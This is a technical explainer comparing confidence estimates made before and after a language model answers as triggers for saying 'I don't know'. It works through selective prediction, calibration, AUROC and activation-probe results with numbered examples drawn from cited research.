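# Pre-answer and post-answer confidence as triggers for abstention in language models

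## Two points at which a model can decline to answer

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It will usually answer a factual question whether or not it learned the fact in training. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. A system can instead abstain, replying "I don't know" when the model's answer would probably be wrong. To abstain on the right questions, the system needs to estimate the model's chance of being correct. It can do this before the model starts its answer or after the answer is complete.

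In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chat models for the title of lead author Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none of the models searched the web (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 gave another, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. The question has a correct answer that a library catalogue would provide, but the models didn't have it.

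Suppose an operator wants answers only when they are more than 75% likely to be correct. On the pre-answer route, the system uses the question alone to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The wording offers some clues, since the question names a person who is not widely known and requires an exact title. If the estimate is 0.10, the system returns "I don't know" without generating a title. If it is 0.90, the model writes a title and the user sees it without any further check.

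On the post-answer route, the model first writes an answer, such as the boosting title. A further step then takes the question and the title and estimates the probability that the title is correct. If the estimate is 0.10, the system withholds the title and the user reads "I don't know"; if it is 0.90, the system releases the title. To the user, this refusal looks the same as one made before answering, but the system has already used compute to generate the withheld answer.

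The two estimates also apply to different things. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A post-answer estimate applies to one of those dates, while a pre-answer estimate has to cover any answer the model might give. The natural target for a pre-answer estimate is therefore the success rate, which is the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are correct (here, none out of three).

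Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named the two estimates P(IK) and P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. They trained an extra output on the model to produce it. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, collects both kinds of estimate for every question, so the two can be compared directly.

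Both routes are part of a wider scheme. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines the decision as a function of the query x and the response y. The system abstains if any of three scores falls below its own threshold: a(x), the degree to which the query can be answered; c(x, y), the model's confidence in its response; and h, the fit of query and response with human values such as safety and privacy. The published version also allows partial abstention, where a system hedges instead of refusing outright. The confidence score needs a written response. Answerability needs only the query, but it doesn't depend on who tries to answer, and the dissertation question would pass. The formula has no separate term for an estimate, made in advance, that this particular model lacks this particular fact.

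### Measuring a system that may stay silent

Answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold is called selective prediction, and the idea is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970 and supply the definitions that later work builds on. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f makes predictions, and the selection function g gives, for each input, the probability of accepting the prediction. Two quantities describe the pair:

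- Coverage is the average of g over all inputs. If g is always 0 or 1, this is simply the share of questions that get an answer.
- Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is the share of given answers that are wrong, and selective accuracy is one minus it.

A system can nearly always lower its risk by reducing coverage, and it can avoid all mistakes by answering no questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some distributions, a learner that guarantees zero risk must reject every input, even with linear classifiers and noise-free data.

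Their g takes only the input. This loses no information for an ordinary classifier, because the label is a fixed function of the input and g could compute it. A language model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same question, so it matters whether the score takes the sampled answer into account. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which applies selective prediction to models that caption and classify images, therefore defines the score on both the input and the output.

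Ten invented questions are enough to work through the measures by hand. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence. For each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective accuracy of a system that answers every question down to that row and declines the rest. Score B is used later.

| Question | Score A | Score B | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
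| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.94 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.88 | wrong | 60% | 67% |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.86 | right | 70% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.83 | wrong | 80% | 63% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | wrong | 90% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.81 | wrong | 100% | 50% |

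The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, it rises from zero risk at 30% coverage to 50% risk at full coverage, with small dips where a right answer follows a wrong one. A threshold of 0.75 on score A corresponds to one point on the curve, where the system answers questions 1 to 3 and gets them all right. It also declines questions 5 and 7, which the model would have answered correctly. Selective accuracy doesn't measure this over-abstention.

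AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. Questions 1, 2 and 3 each outrank all five wrong answers, question 5 outranks four, and question 7 outranks three. The AUROC is therefore 22 out of 25, or 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Kadavath and colleagues use the term AUROC for both separating questions a model can answer from those it can't and separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The AUROCs of a pre-answer score and a post-answer score may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

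Calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To calculate it, we sort the cases by confidence, divide them into groups, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, but our ten questions are only enough for two. Score A averages 0.80 in the top five, where four answers are right, and 0.20 in the bottom five, where one is right. Both gaps are zero, so the calibration error is zero, although two groups make for a coarse test.

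### Where the threshold comes from

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it in terms of losses. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct prediction has no loss and a rejection has a fixed loss ε, the system should predict whenever the expected loss of predicting is below ε. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when p exceeds 1 − ε.

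Kalai and colleagues put the same rule in the form of an exam. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t.

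A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points at 0.9. At a target of 0.75, a guess at the dissertation title with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6. At a target of zero, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Most published tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

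Some operators can't put a number on how bad an error is. They can instead set a maximum risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy, which is to abstain when the chance of error is above a cut-off and, where needed, to use a weighted coin toss for cases exactly at the cut-off.

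### Good ranking, bad numbers

All of this assumes that the system has access to p, but it only has a score, which can rank the questions very well even when its values are badly off. Score B in the table is score A compressed into the range from 0.8 to 1. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.88 and the risk-coverage curve is the same. But the top five questions now have an average score of 0.96 and an actual accuracy of 0.80, while the bottom five have an average score of 0.84 and an actual accuracy of 0.20. These gaps of 0.16 and 0.64 average to a calibration error of 0.40.

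Under the exam rule with t at 0.75, the system answers three questions with score A and earns 3 points. With score B it answers all ten, loses 3 points for each of the five it gets wrong, and finishes on −10. Raising the threshold for score B to 0.95 makes the system answer the same three questions as with score A, but 0.95 can't be derived from the exam rule. The operator would have to find it by trying thresholds on questions with known answers.

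A fixed threshold t derived from the costs therefore needs calibrated scores, at least near t, so that the cases scoring above t are those whose chance of being correct is above t. A threshold fitted to labelled examples needs only scores that rank the cases correctly, which is the condition Franc and colleagues set for what they call a proper uncertainty score. Calibration alone does not make a score useful for abstention. If every question in the table scored 0.5, the calibration error would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5, but any threshold would accept all ten questions or none.

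The example also shows why comparisons between triggers should use matched coverage, meaning that the model answers the same share of questions under each. Scores A and B have the same selective accuracy when the model answers three questions under each. A common threshold of 0.75 makes A look better, with a selective accuracy of 100% compared with 50% for B.

Real scores behave like score B. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) plots calibration curves for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 31 datasets and finds that many curves are too high or too low throughout, even where the scores rank cases well. The ranking isn't always reliable. The AUROC for predicting the model's own failures ranges from about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to nearly 0.9, and is highest on tasks where the model is already strong.

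Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show that using a poorly calibrated confidence score can be worse than always abstaining. They had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, write short answers to 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, and computed P(True) for each answer. They then calibrated the scores with a logistic curve fitted on 500 other questions. The curve changes the values but keeps their order, so both versions have an AUROC of 0.779. Their scoring rule is the exam rule multiplied by 1 − t, and the results are averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. With the raw score, the system released answers to 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. It averaged −0.075 per question, whereas always abstaining would have scored zero. With the calibrated score, it released answers to 20.2% of the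 questions, of which 23.0% were wrong, and averaged +0.024.

Calibration corrected the confidence values but could not change how they ranked the answers. At a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated filter released only two of 2,000 answers (both correct), because hardly any calibrated scores were that high. A separately trained scorer with an AUROC of 0.852 released 20.9% at the same threshold, and 11.3% of those were wrong. When Terven and colleagues applied the TriviaQA calibration curve unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 63.6% of the released answers were wrong, and the filter did worse than if it had released no answers. Some of those errors result from grading by exact match. In a reviewed sample of 150 responses, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right, though the sample was stratified and so does not give an overall rate.

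### "I don't know" as something the model writes

A threshold is a rule outside the model, but developers can also train the model itself to choose between answering and writing "I don't know". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) states that methods that train a model to report its confidence usually still need an external rule to turn the number into a decision. The paper's own method instead trains the model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt.

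Training of this kind does not determine whether a model decides to abstain before or after drafting an answer. Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B directly, with its extended reasoning switched off, to reply with either a brief answer or the letters "IDK". A model under that constraint has to choose between answering and abstaining at its first token, before it has generated any of the answer, so its abstention is pre-answer. A model with room to reason can draft a dissertation title, find grounds to doubt it, and then reply "I don't know". That abstention is post-answer, even though no outside filter was involved. A reward based only on the final reply gives both models zero for abstaining.

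## What seeing the answer can add, in theory

A model that drafts an answer before deciding whether to abstain has more evidence than one that decides at its first token. We can use probability theory to calculate how much the extra evidence helps, at least for a judge that uses all the evidence perfectly.

Let s(x) be the chance that the model answers question x correctly, and r(x, y) the chance that answer y, once written, is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two quantities as P(c = 1 | x) and P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), where c is 1 for a correct answer, z is the model's reasoning and ŷ is the answer it reached. The value of r depends on what the judge knows. It is always 0 or 1 for a judge with the answer key, but for a judge with partial evidence it is the share of correct answers among all cases that look the same to that judge.

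If the judge of the answer also has all the evidence behind s, then s(x) is the average of r(x, y) over the answers the model might give. Suppose a model asked for a birthday gives one date in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%, and the judge puts their chances of being correct at 0.7 and 0.2. Then s is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.50. Reading the answer moves the estimate up to 0.7 or down to 0.2, but the average over many attempts is still 0.50. If a system's confidence tends to rise after the model answers, that confidence was miscalibrated before the answer, after it, or both.

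The relation also determines how to train each estimate. Finlay and colleagues train the pre-answer estimate to predict the success rate, and the post-answer estimate to predict whether the one answer it follows is correct. A post-answer estimate trained on the success rate would learn s and lose the information that distinguishes one answer from another.

To see how much there is to lose, let m be the average of r over all questions and answers, and write

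r − m = (s − m) + (r − s).

Square both sides and take the average. The cross-term disappears, because s − m is fixed for any one question while r − s averages zero over its answers. This leaves

Var(r) = Var(s) + E[Var(r | x)].

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) use it to split the noise in benchmark scores into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. For abstention, both triggers can use the differences between questions. A pre-answer score can't reflect any of the differences between answers to the same question, because it has one value per question.

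An ideal judge of the answer therefore never does worse than an ideal judge of the question at the same coverage. The optimal strategy of Franc and colleagues accepts the cases with the lowest chance of error. If each case is a question together with its answer, those are the cases with the highest r. A rule based on s can also be applied to these cases, but it ignores the answer, so it can at most match the optimal strategy.

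### A hundred questions worked by hand

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 40% accuracy. On average, it gets 45 easy and 20 hard questions right, or 65 in all. A pre-answer score can separate the easy questions from the hard ones. A post-answer score can do that too, and it also incorporates the result of a check that passes 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones.

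On average, 40.5 of the 45 right answers to easy questions pass, as do 1.25 of the 5 wrong ones. The same calculation for the hard questions gives four groups, listed here from best to worst.

| Group | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, passed | 41.75 | 40.5 | 97.0% |
| Hard, passed | 25.5 | 18 | 70.6% |
| Easy, failed | 8.25 | 4.5 | 54.5% |
| Hard, failed | 24.5 | 2 | 8.2% |
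| All | 100 | 65 | 65.0% |

At 50% coverage, a system that uses only question type answers the 50 easy questions and gets 90% of them right. If it also uses the check, it releases all 41.75 answers in the top group and 8.25 from the second. About 46.3 of those 50 answers are right (40.5 + 8.25 × 0.706), an accuracy of 92.6%.

The gain is larger if the operator fixes accuracy at 85% and maximizes coverage. With question type alone, the system can add n hard questions to the 50 easy ones as long as (45 + 0.4n)/(50 + n) is at least 0.85. The limit is n = 5.6, so coverage is about 56%. With the check, the top two groups contain 67.25 answers, of which 58.5 (87%) are right. The system can add about 4.4 more from the third group before accuracy falls below 85%, which brings coverage to about 72%.

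The gains differ because they depend on which answers the check brings in. At 50% coverage, it only replaces 8.25 easy answers that failed the check with 8.25 hard ones that passed. Those hard answers are right 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the easy ones they replace. At 85% accuracy, any answers beyond the first 50 that the system gives without the check must be to hard questions, which it gets right 40% of the time.

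Var(s) is 0.0625, since both types lie 0.25 from the overall average of 0.65. For a judge with the answer key, Var(r) is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275, so differences between answers to the same question account for 0.165, nearly three-quarters of the total. With the imperfect check, Var(r) is 0.1236 and those differences account for 0.0611, about 37% of the 0.165 that reading the answer could reveal.

A positive second term doesn't guarantee a gain at every coverage. If the check were a weaker one that passed 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, easy answers that failed it would still be right 88% of the time, compared with 44% for hard answers that passed. At 50% coverage, the system would therefore release the same 50 easy answers as before, with no gain in accuracy.

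### When the model always gives the same answer

Many systems use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Apart from small numerical effects in the hardware, the answer is then a function of the question, as it is for an ordinary classifier. So r(x, y) equals s(x), and the second term of the variance is zero. The data processing inequality, a result in Shannon's information theory, shows that no computation on the question can yield more information about correctness than the question already contains.

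A written answer can still make the judge's work far easier. Suppose the question asks for a factor of a very large number. Once the model has written down an answer, the judge can check it with one division. Predicting from the number alone whether the model will find a factor could take as much work as finding one.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a measure that fits such cases. Its example is a message encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about the message's subject. But the encrypted version is close to useless to a reader with limited computation, and decrypting it creates usable information.

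The definition starts from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about an outcome given some input is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach with that input. Usable information is the fall in this uncertainty when the observer gets the input. If V contains every possible function, the measure reduces to Shannon's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend it to what a second input adds to a first. With the question as the first input and the written answer as the second, the quantity is

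I(y → c | x) = H(c | x) − H(c | x, y),

where both uncertainties on the right are the lowest that predictors in V can reach. Under greedy decoding it is zero for an observer with unlimited computation, and it can be well above zero for a limited one.

For the hundred questions, an observer who knows only that the model gets 65% right has an uncertainty of 0.934 bits per question. Knowing the question type lowers this by 0.214 bits, to 0.720. Adding the result of the check lowers it to 0.486, a further reduction of 0.234 bits, which is slightly more than the reduction from the question type.

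This arithmetic also holds if the model does not answer at random. Suppose decoding is greedy, and the model always gets the same 45 easy and 20 hard questions right. The table is unchanged for a system that can recognise only the question type and the result of the check. But an observer able to run the model and verify its answers could now predict all 100 outcomes from the questions and release 65 answers with no errors, although this would amount to writing the answers first. For a greedy model, the difference between the two triggers is therefore only how much computation the system does before it decides. For a model that samples, writing also determines which answer comes up, which no amount of prior computation on the question could do.

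*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and likewise finds that deterministic computation can create information for such an observer.

### Where the guarantee stops

Xu and colleagues' proof that extra input never hurts requires one condition, which they call optional ignorance. For every prediction that a member of V can produce, V must also contain a predictor that gives that prediction whatever the input. The observer can then always ignore the extra input. A linear classifier meets the condition by setting some of its weights to zero.

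A language model prompted to say whether an answer is true is a single predictor, not the best one from a set, so nothing ensures that its output is at least as good with the answer in the prompt as without it. A fluent false answer may raise its confidence when it should lower it. Developers do select a trained judge from a set, but they use a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues' error bounds loosen as the set grows more complex, because a flexible judge can fit chance patterns in its training data.

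A judge that neglects the question can also do worse than the pre-answer score. If the original check from the hundred questions is used without the question type, it passes 67.25 answers, 87.0% of them right, and the system cannot rank them further. Its accuracy at 50% coverage is therefore 87.0%, below the 90% that question type alone achieves, even though the check alone has the higher AUROC (0.825 versus 0.775). The guarantee applies only to a judge that keeps all the information in the pre-answer score and adds to it.

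Existing scores are often far from ideal. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 of them on four tasks with three open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, and found none consistently reliable. On a task that tested whether answers stuck to the supplied documents, counting the tokens in Llama-2-13B's response detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for P(True). Where researchers have measured pre-answer and post-answer confidence on the same questions, waiting for the answer has usually helped, but only modestly, as Kale found for confidence that models state in words.

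### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A post-answer score may get all its accuracy from recognising hard questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a confidence score that gives every easy answer 0.95 and every hard answer 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC over all the answers (the pooled AUROC) is 0.95. But it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

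They measure that ability with within-question discrimination. They sample 30 responses to each question and pair every correct response with every incorrect response to the same question. The measure is the share of pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs. The published formula gives no credit for ties. Later work counts a tie as half, so any score based on the question alone gets exactly 0.5.

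Across nine models and four reasoning benchmarks, P(True) had the highest within-question discrimination of the four methods, at 62.3%. Asking the model to rate its response as 0 or 1 had the lowest, at 52.2%. After rescaling, however, the 0-or-1 rating had the lowest calibration error, at 0.005 compared with 0.030 for P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues also used the scores to weight votes among sampled answers. With ten responses per question, weighting by P(True) matched the accuracy of about 18.6 unweighted responses, while weighting by the 0-or-1 rating matched about 11.1.

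Pooled AUROC hides such differences because few of its pairs come from the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. With equal numbers of sampled answers per question, λ is at most one divided by the number of questions. In the hundred-question example it is 0.7%, even though nearly three-quarters of the variance in correctness lies within questions. If each question has only one answer, λ is zero.

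Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured both parts for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with 512 responses per question. One of their scores takes the gap between the model's raw scores for the most probable and the twentieth most probable token, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.799 when pooled across questions, but 0.583 for pairs from the same question. For Gemma 4-26B, the pooled AUROC was 0.763 and the within-question AUROC was 0.498, which is no better than chance. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that pooling can also distort comparisons between methods, because combining sets of different difficulty can reverse the order of two methods that holds within each set.

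A system that answers each question once never has to choose between two answers to the same question, so pooled AUROC measures the ranking it needs. But pooled AUROC doesn't show whether reading the answer contributed anything. If all of a score's success comes from differences between questions, a pre-answer estimate could in principle perform as well without generating an answer. Bulut shows how well difficulty alone can predict success. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, predicting each attempt's success from the model's other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the question or the solution.

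Some judges detect differences between answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports a trained scorer that ranks correct responses above incorrect ones to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares attempts at questions with the same difficulty score and finds that confidence stated in words has an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. Matching on a difficulty score is a looser control than using the same question, since two questions with equal scores can still differ.

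Neither within-question measure works with greedy decoding, which produces only one answer per question. Bulut's alternative is to build the best available predictor from the question alone and test whether further signals improve it. In one such test, a baseline using the problem's difficulty level, topic and wording, and the model's identity, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change was −0.05 to +0.17, too wide to rule out either no gain or a substantial one.

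## Predicting success from the question alone

A pre-answer signal can use clues such as a question's topic and wording, as Bulut's baseline did, and also the computation a language model performs while reading the question. Researchers have used that computation by training an extra output on the model, fitting small classifiers to its internal activations, or asking the model whether it will succeed.

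### An extra output trained on the success rate

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters, without chat training, to predict P(IK) through an added output read at the last token of the question. Training adjusted the whole model along with this output. For each TriviaQA training question, the model sampled 30 answers, and a string comparison marked each one right or wrong. A question with 20 right answers went into the training set 30 times, 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The prediction that minimises the loss on those 30 copies is 20/30, so the labels train the output to give the model's success rate on the question.

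A high success rate doesn't always mean that the model has learned a fact. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans. This isn't a problem for abstention, which depends only on whether the answer will be correct.

The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's P(IK) for separating questions with a success rate above 0.5 from the rest. In the last column, the training data covered every listed task except GSM8K.

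| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but it did only a little better than guessing on LAMBADA and GSM8K. Training on more varied data improved its predictions even on GSM8K, which neither training set included.

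The values transferred less well than the rankings. After trivia training, P(IK) was low for all LAMBADA passages, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have made the system decline passages that the model could complete. On GSM8K, P(IK) was mostly too low after trivia training and too high after training on four tasks.

P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although training had used only bare questions. Hints for maths problems also raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than good ones did, but they still raised it somewhat, so P(IK) may be too high in systems that retrieve documents of uneven quality.

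These results would also be possible if P(IK) measured how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models, A and B, with the same 12-billion-parameter design but different pretraining data. They picked out the TriviaQA test questions that only one of the two answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's.

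Each model had a higher average P(IK) on its own set of questions, so part of the signal is specific to the model. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have the higher average on the same set. But the gap is only about six percentage points, so on these questions P(IK) is a weak guide to which model will answer correctly.

### A direction in the activations

P(IK) requires further training of the model. A probe leaves the model as it is and reads a property, such as coming success, from its activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each question, let the model answer with greedy decoding, and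 marked the answer right or wrong. They then averaged the activations separately over the questions the model got right and the questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong.

A new question's score is its distance along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the "right" side. Its second number has no effect because the two averages don't differ there. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same and adds almost no computation beyond processing the question. Training on 2,560 labelled questions gave the same performance as training on the full set of 48,540.

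Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two alternatives. One is a text-only predictor, a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. It does not use the activations of the model being tested. The other is the percentage confidence that the tested model gives when prompted. The researchers fitted the direction and the text-only predictor on TriviaQA alone. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

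| Test questions | Direction | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

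On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the direction for five of the six models. A version built from decision trees beat the direction for all six, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.90. The direction is a crude classifier, computed as the difference between two averages, and a better one might extract more from the activations. Even so, a system that handles only trivia could predict its model's failures well without using the model's activations.

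The order reversed on questions about birth years, cities and sums, where the direction outperformed the text-only predictor for every model. The text-only predictor had presumably learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which didn't help it predict success on sums.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say the direction is weak on mathematical reasoning, and sometimes say it is weak on arithmetic. Their results rule out arithmetic itself as the problem, since the direction ranks questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" well. It fails on GSM8K, where the model has to work out which calculations to do and then do several in a row.

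As with P(IK), a good ranking did not guarantee a usable threshold. For Ministral 8B on the city questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.84. But with the threshold chosen on TriviaQA, its predictions of right or wrong had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. A direction and threshold fitted to city questions reached an accuracy of 0.77.

Some of the models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer. The questions that got this reply had lower scores than those the models attempted and got wrong, which suggests a link between the direction and the models' abstentions. However, "I don't know" replies counted as wrong answers when the direction was computed, which may explain part of the difference.

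### Probes trained on mathematics and code

A probe can predict success on word problems if it is trained on them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic regressions to activations, using labelled problems from the target benchmark and choosing the best layer and token position on held-out data. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also studied, the probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for their trivia direction. The comparison is rough because the two teams prompted the model differently, but it fits the improvement that Kadavath and colleagues got from more varied training. The activations carry information about success on word problems in a form that a probe trained on trivia misses.

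Most of the mathematics probes predict whether the majority answer among five samples will be correct. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a classifier that uses only the words in the problem. The advantage was smaller on programming tasks, where success meant at least one correct program in five attempts. The probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the word-based classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 compared with 0.81.

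For newer models, the most important finding is that the linear probe predicted success less well when the model reasoned more. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and it writes more before answering at higher settings. Going from low to high raised its accuracy on MATH from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information the linear probe missed still seemed to be present in a form that was harder to extract.

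The accuracy figures are for MATH alone, but the AUROCs are averages over three benchmarks, and the separate results are less clear-cut. From low to high, the linear probe's AUROC held steady on MATH (0.848 to 0.855) and fell on GSM8K (0.767 to 0.680). Most of the drop in the average comes from the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, where the AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.375. AIME has 30 questions, and the model got 28 of them right on high, so the 0.375 depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two questions the model missed. The neural network's recovery also comes from AIME, since it did worse than the linear probe on the other two benchmarks.

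Better evidence comes from 2,975 test problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), where accuracy rose from 60.3% on low to 83.7% on high, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Such a decline is plausible because a model that reasons at length can correct its own mistakes, and whether it does so depends on text generated after the probe is applied.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose between models. For each problem, their router picks the option i with the highest value of

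p_i − λ · c_i,

where p_i is the probe's estimate that option i will succeed, c_i is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost counts. The options were GPT-OSS-20B on its three settings and two smaller models. On MATH, the router matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on high at up to 70% lower cost.

Much of that saving is available without a probe. In one configuration, the router got 91.7% of the problems right for $10.35, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 with GPT-OSS-20B on high. But sending every problem to GPT-OSS-20B on medium got 91.4% right for $11.78, so the router was 0.3 points more accurate and 12% cheaper than that simpler policy. A router with perfect predictions would have got 95.7% right for $6.37, so better predictions would considerably improve both accuracy and cost.

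### Asking the model before it answers

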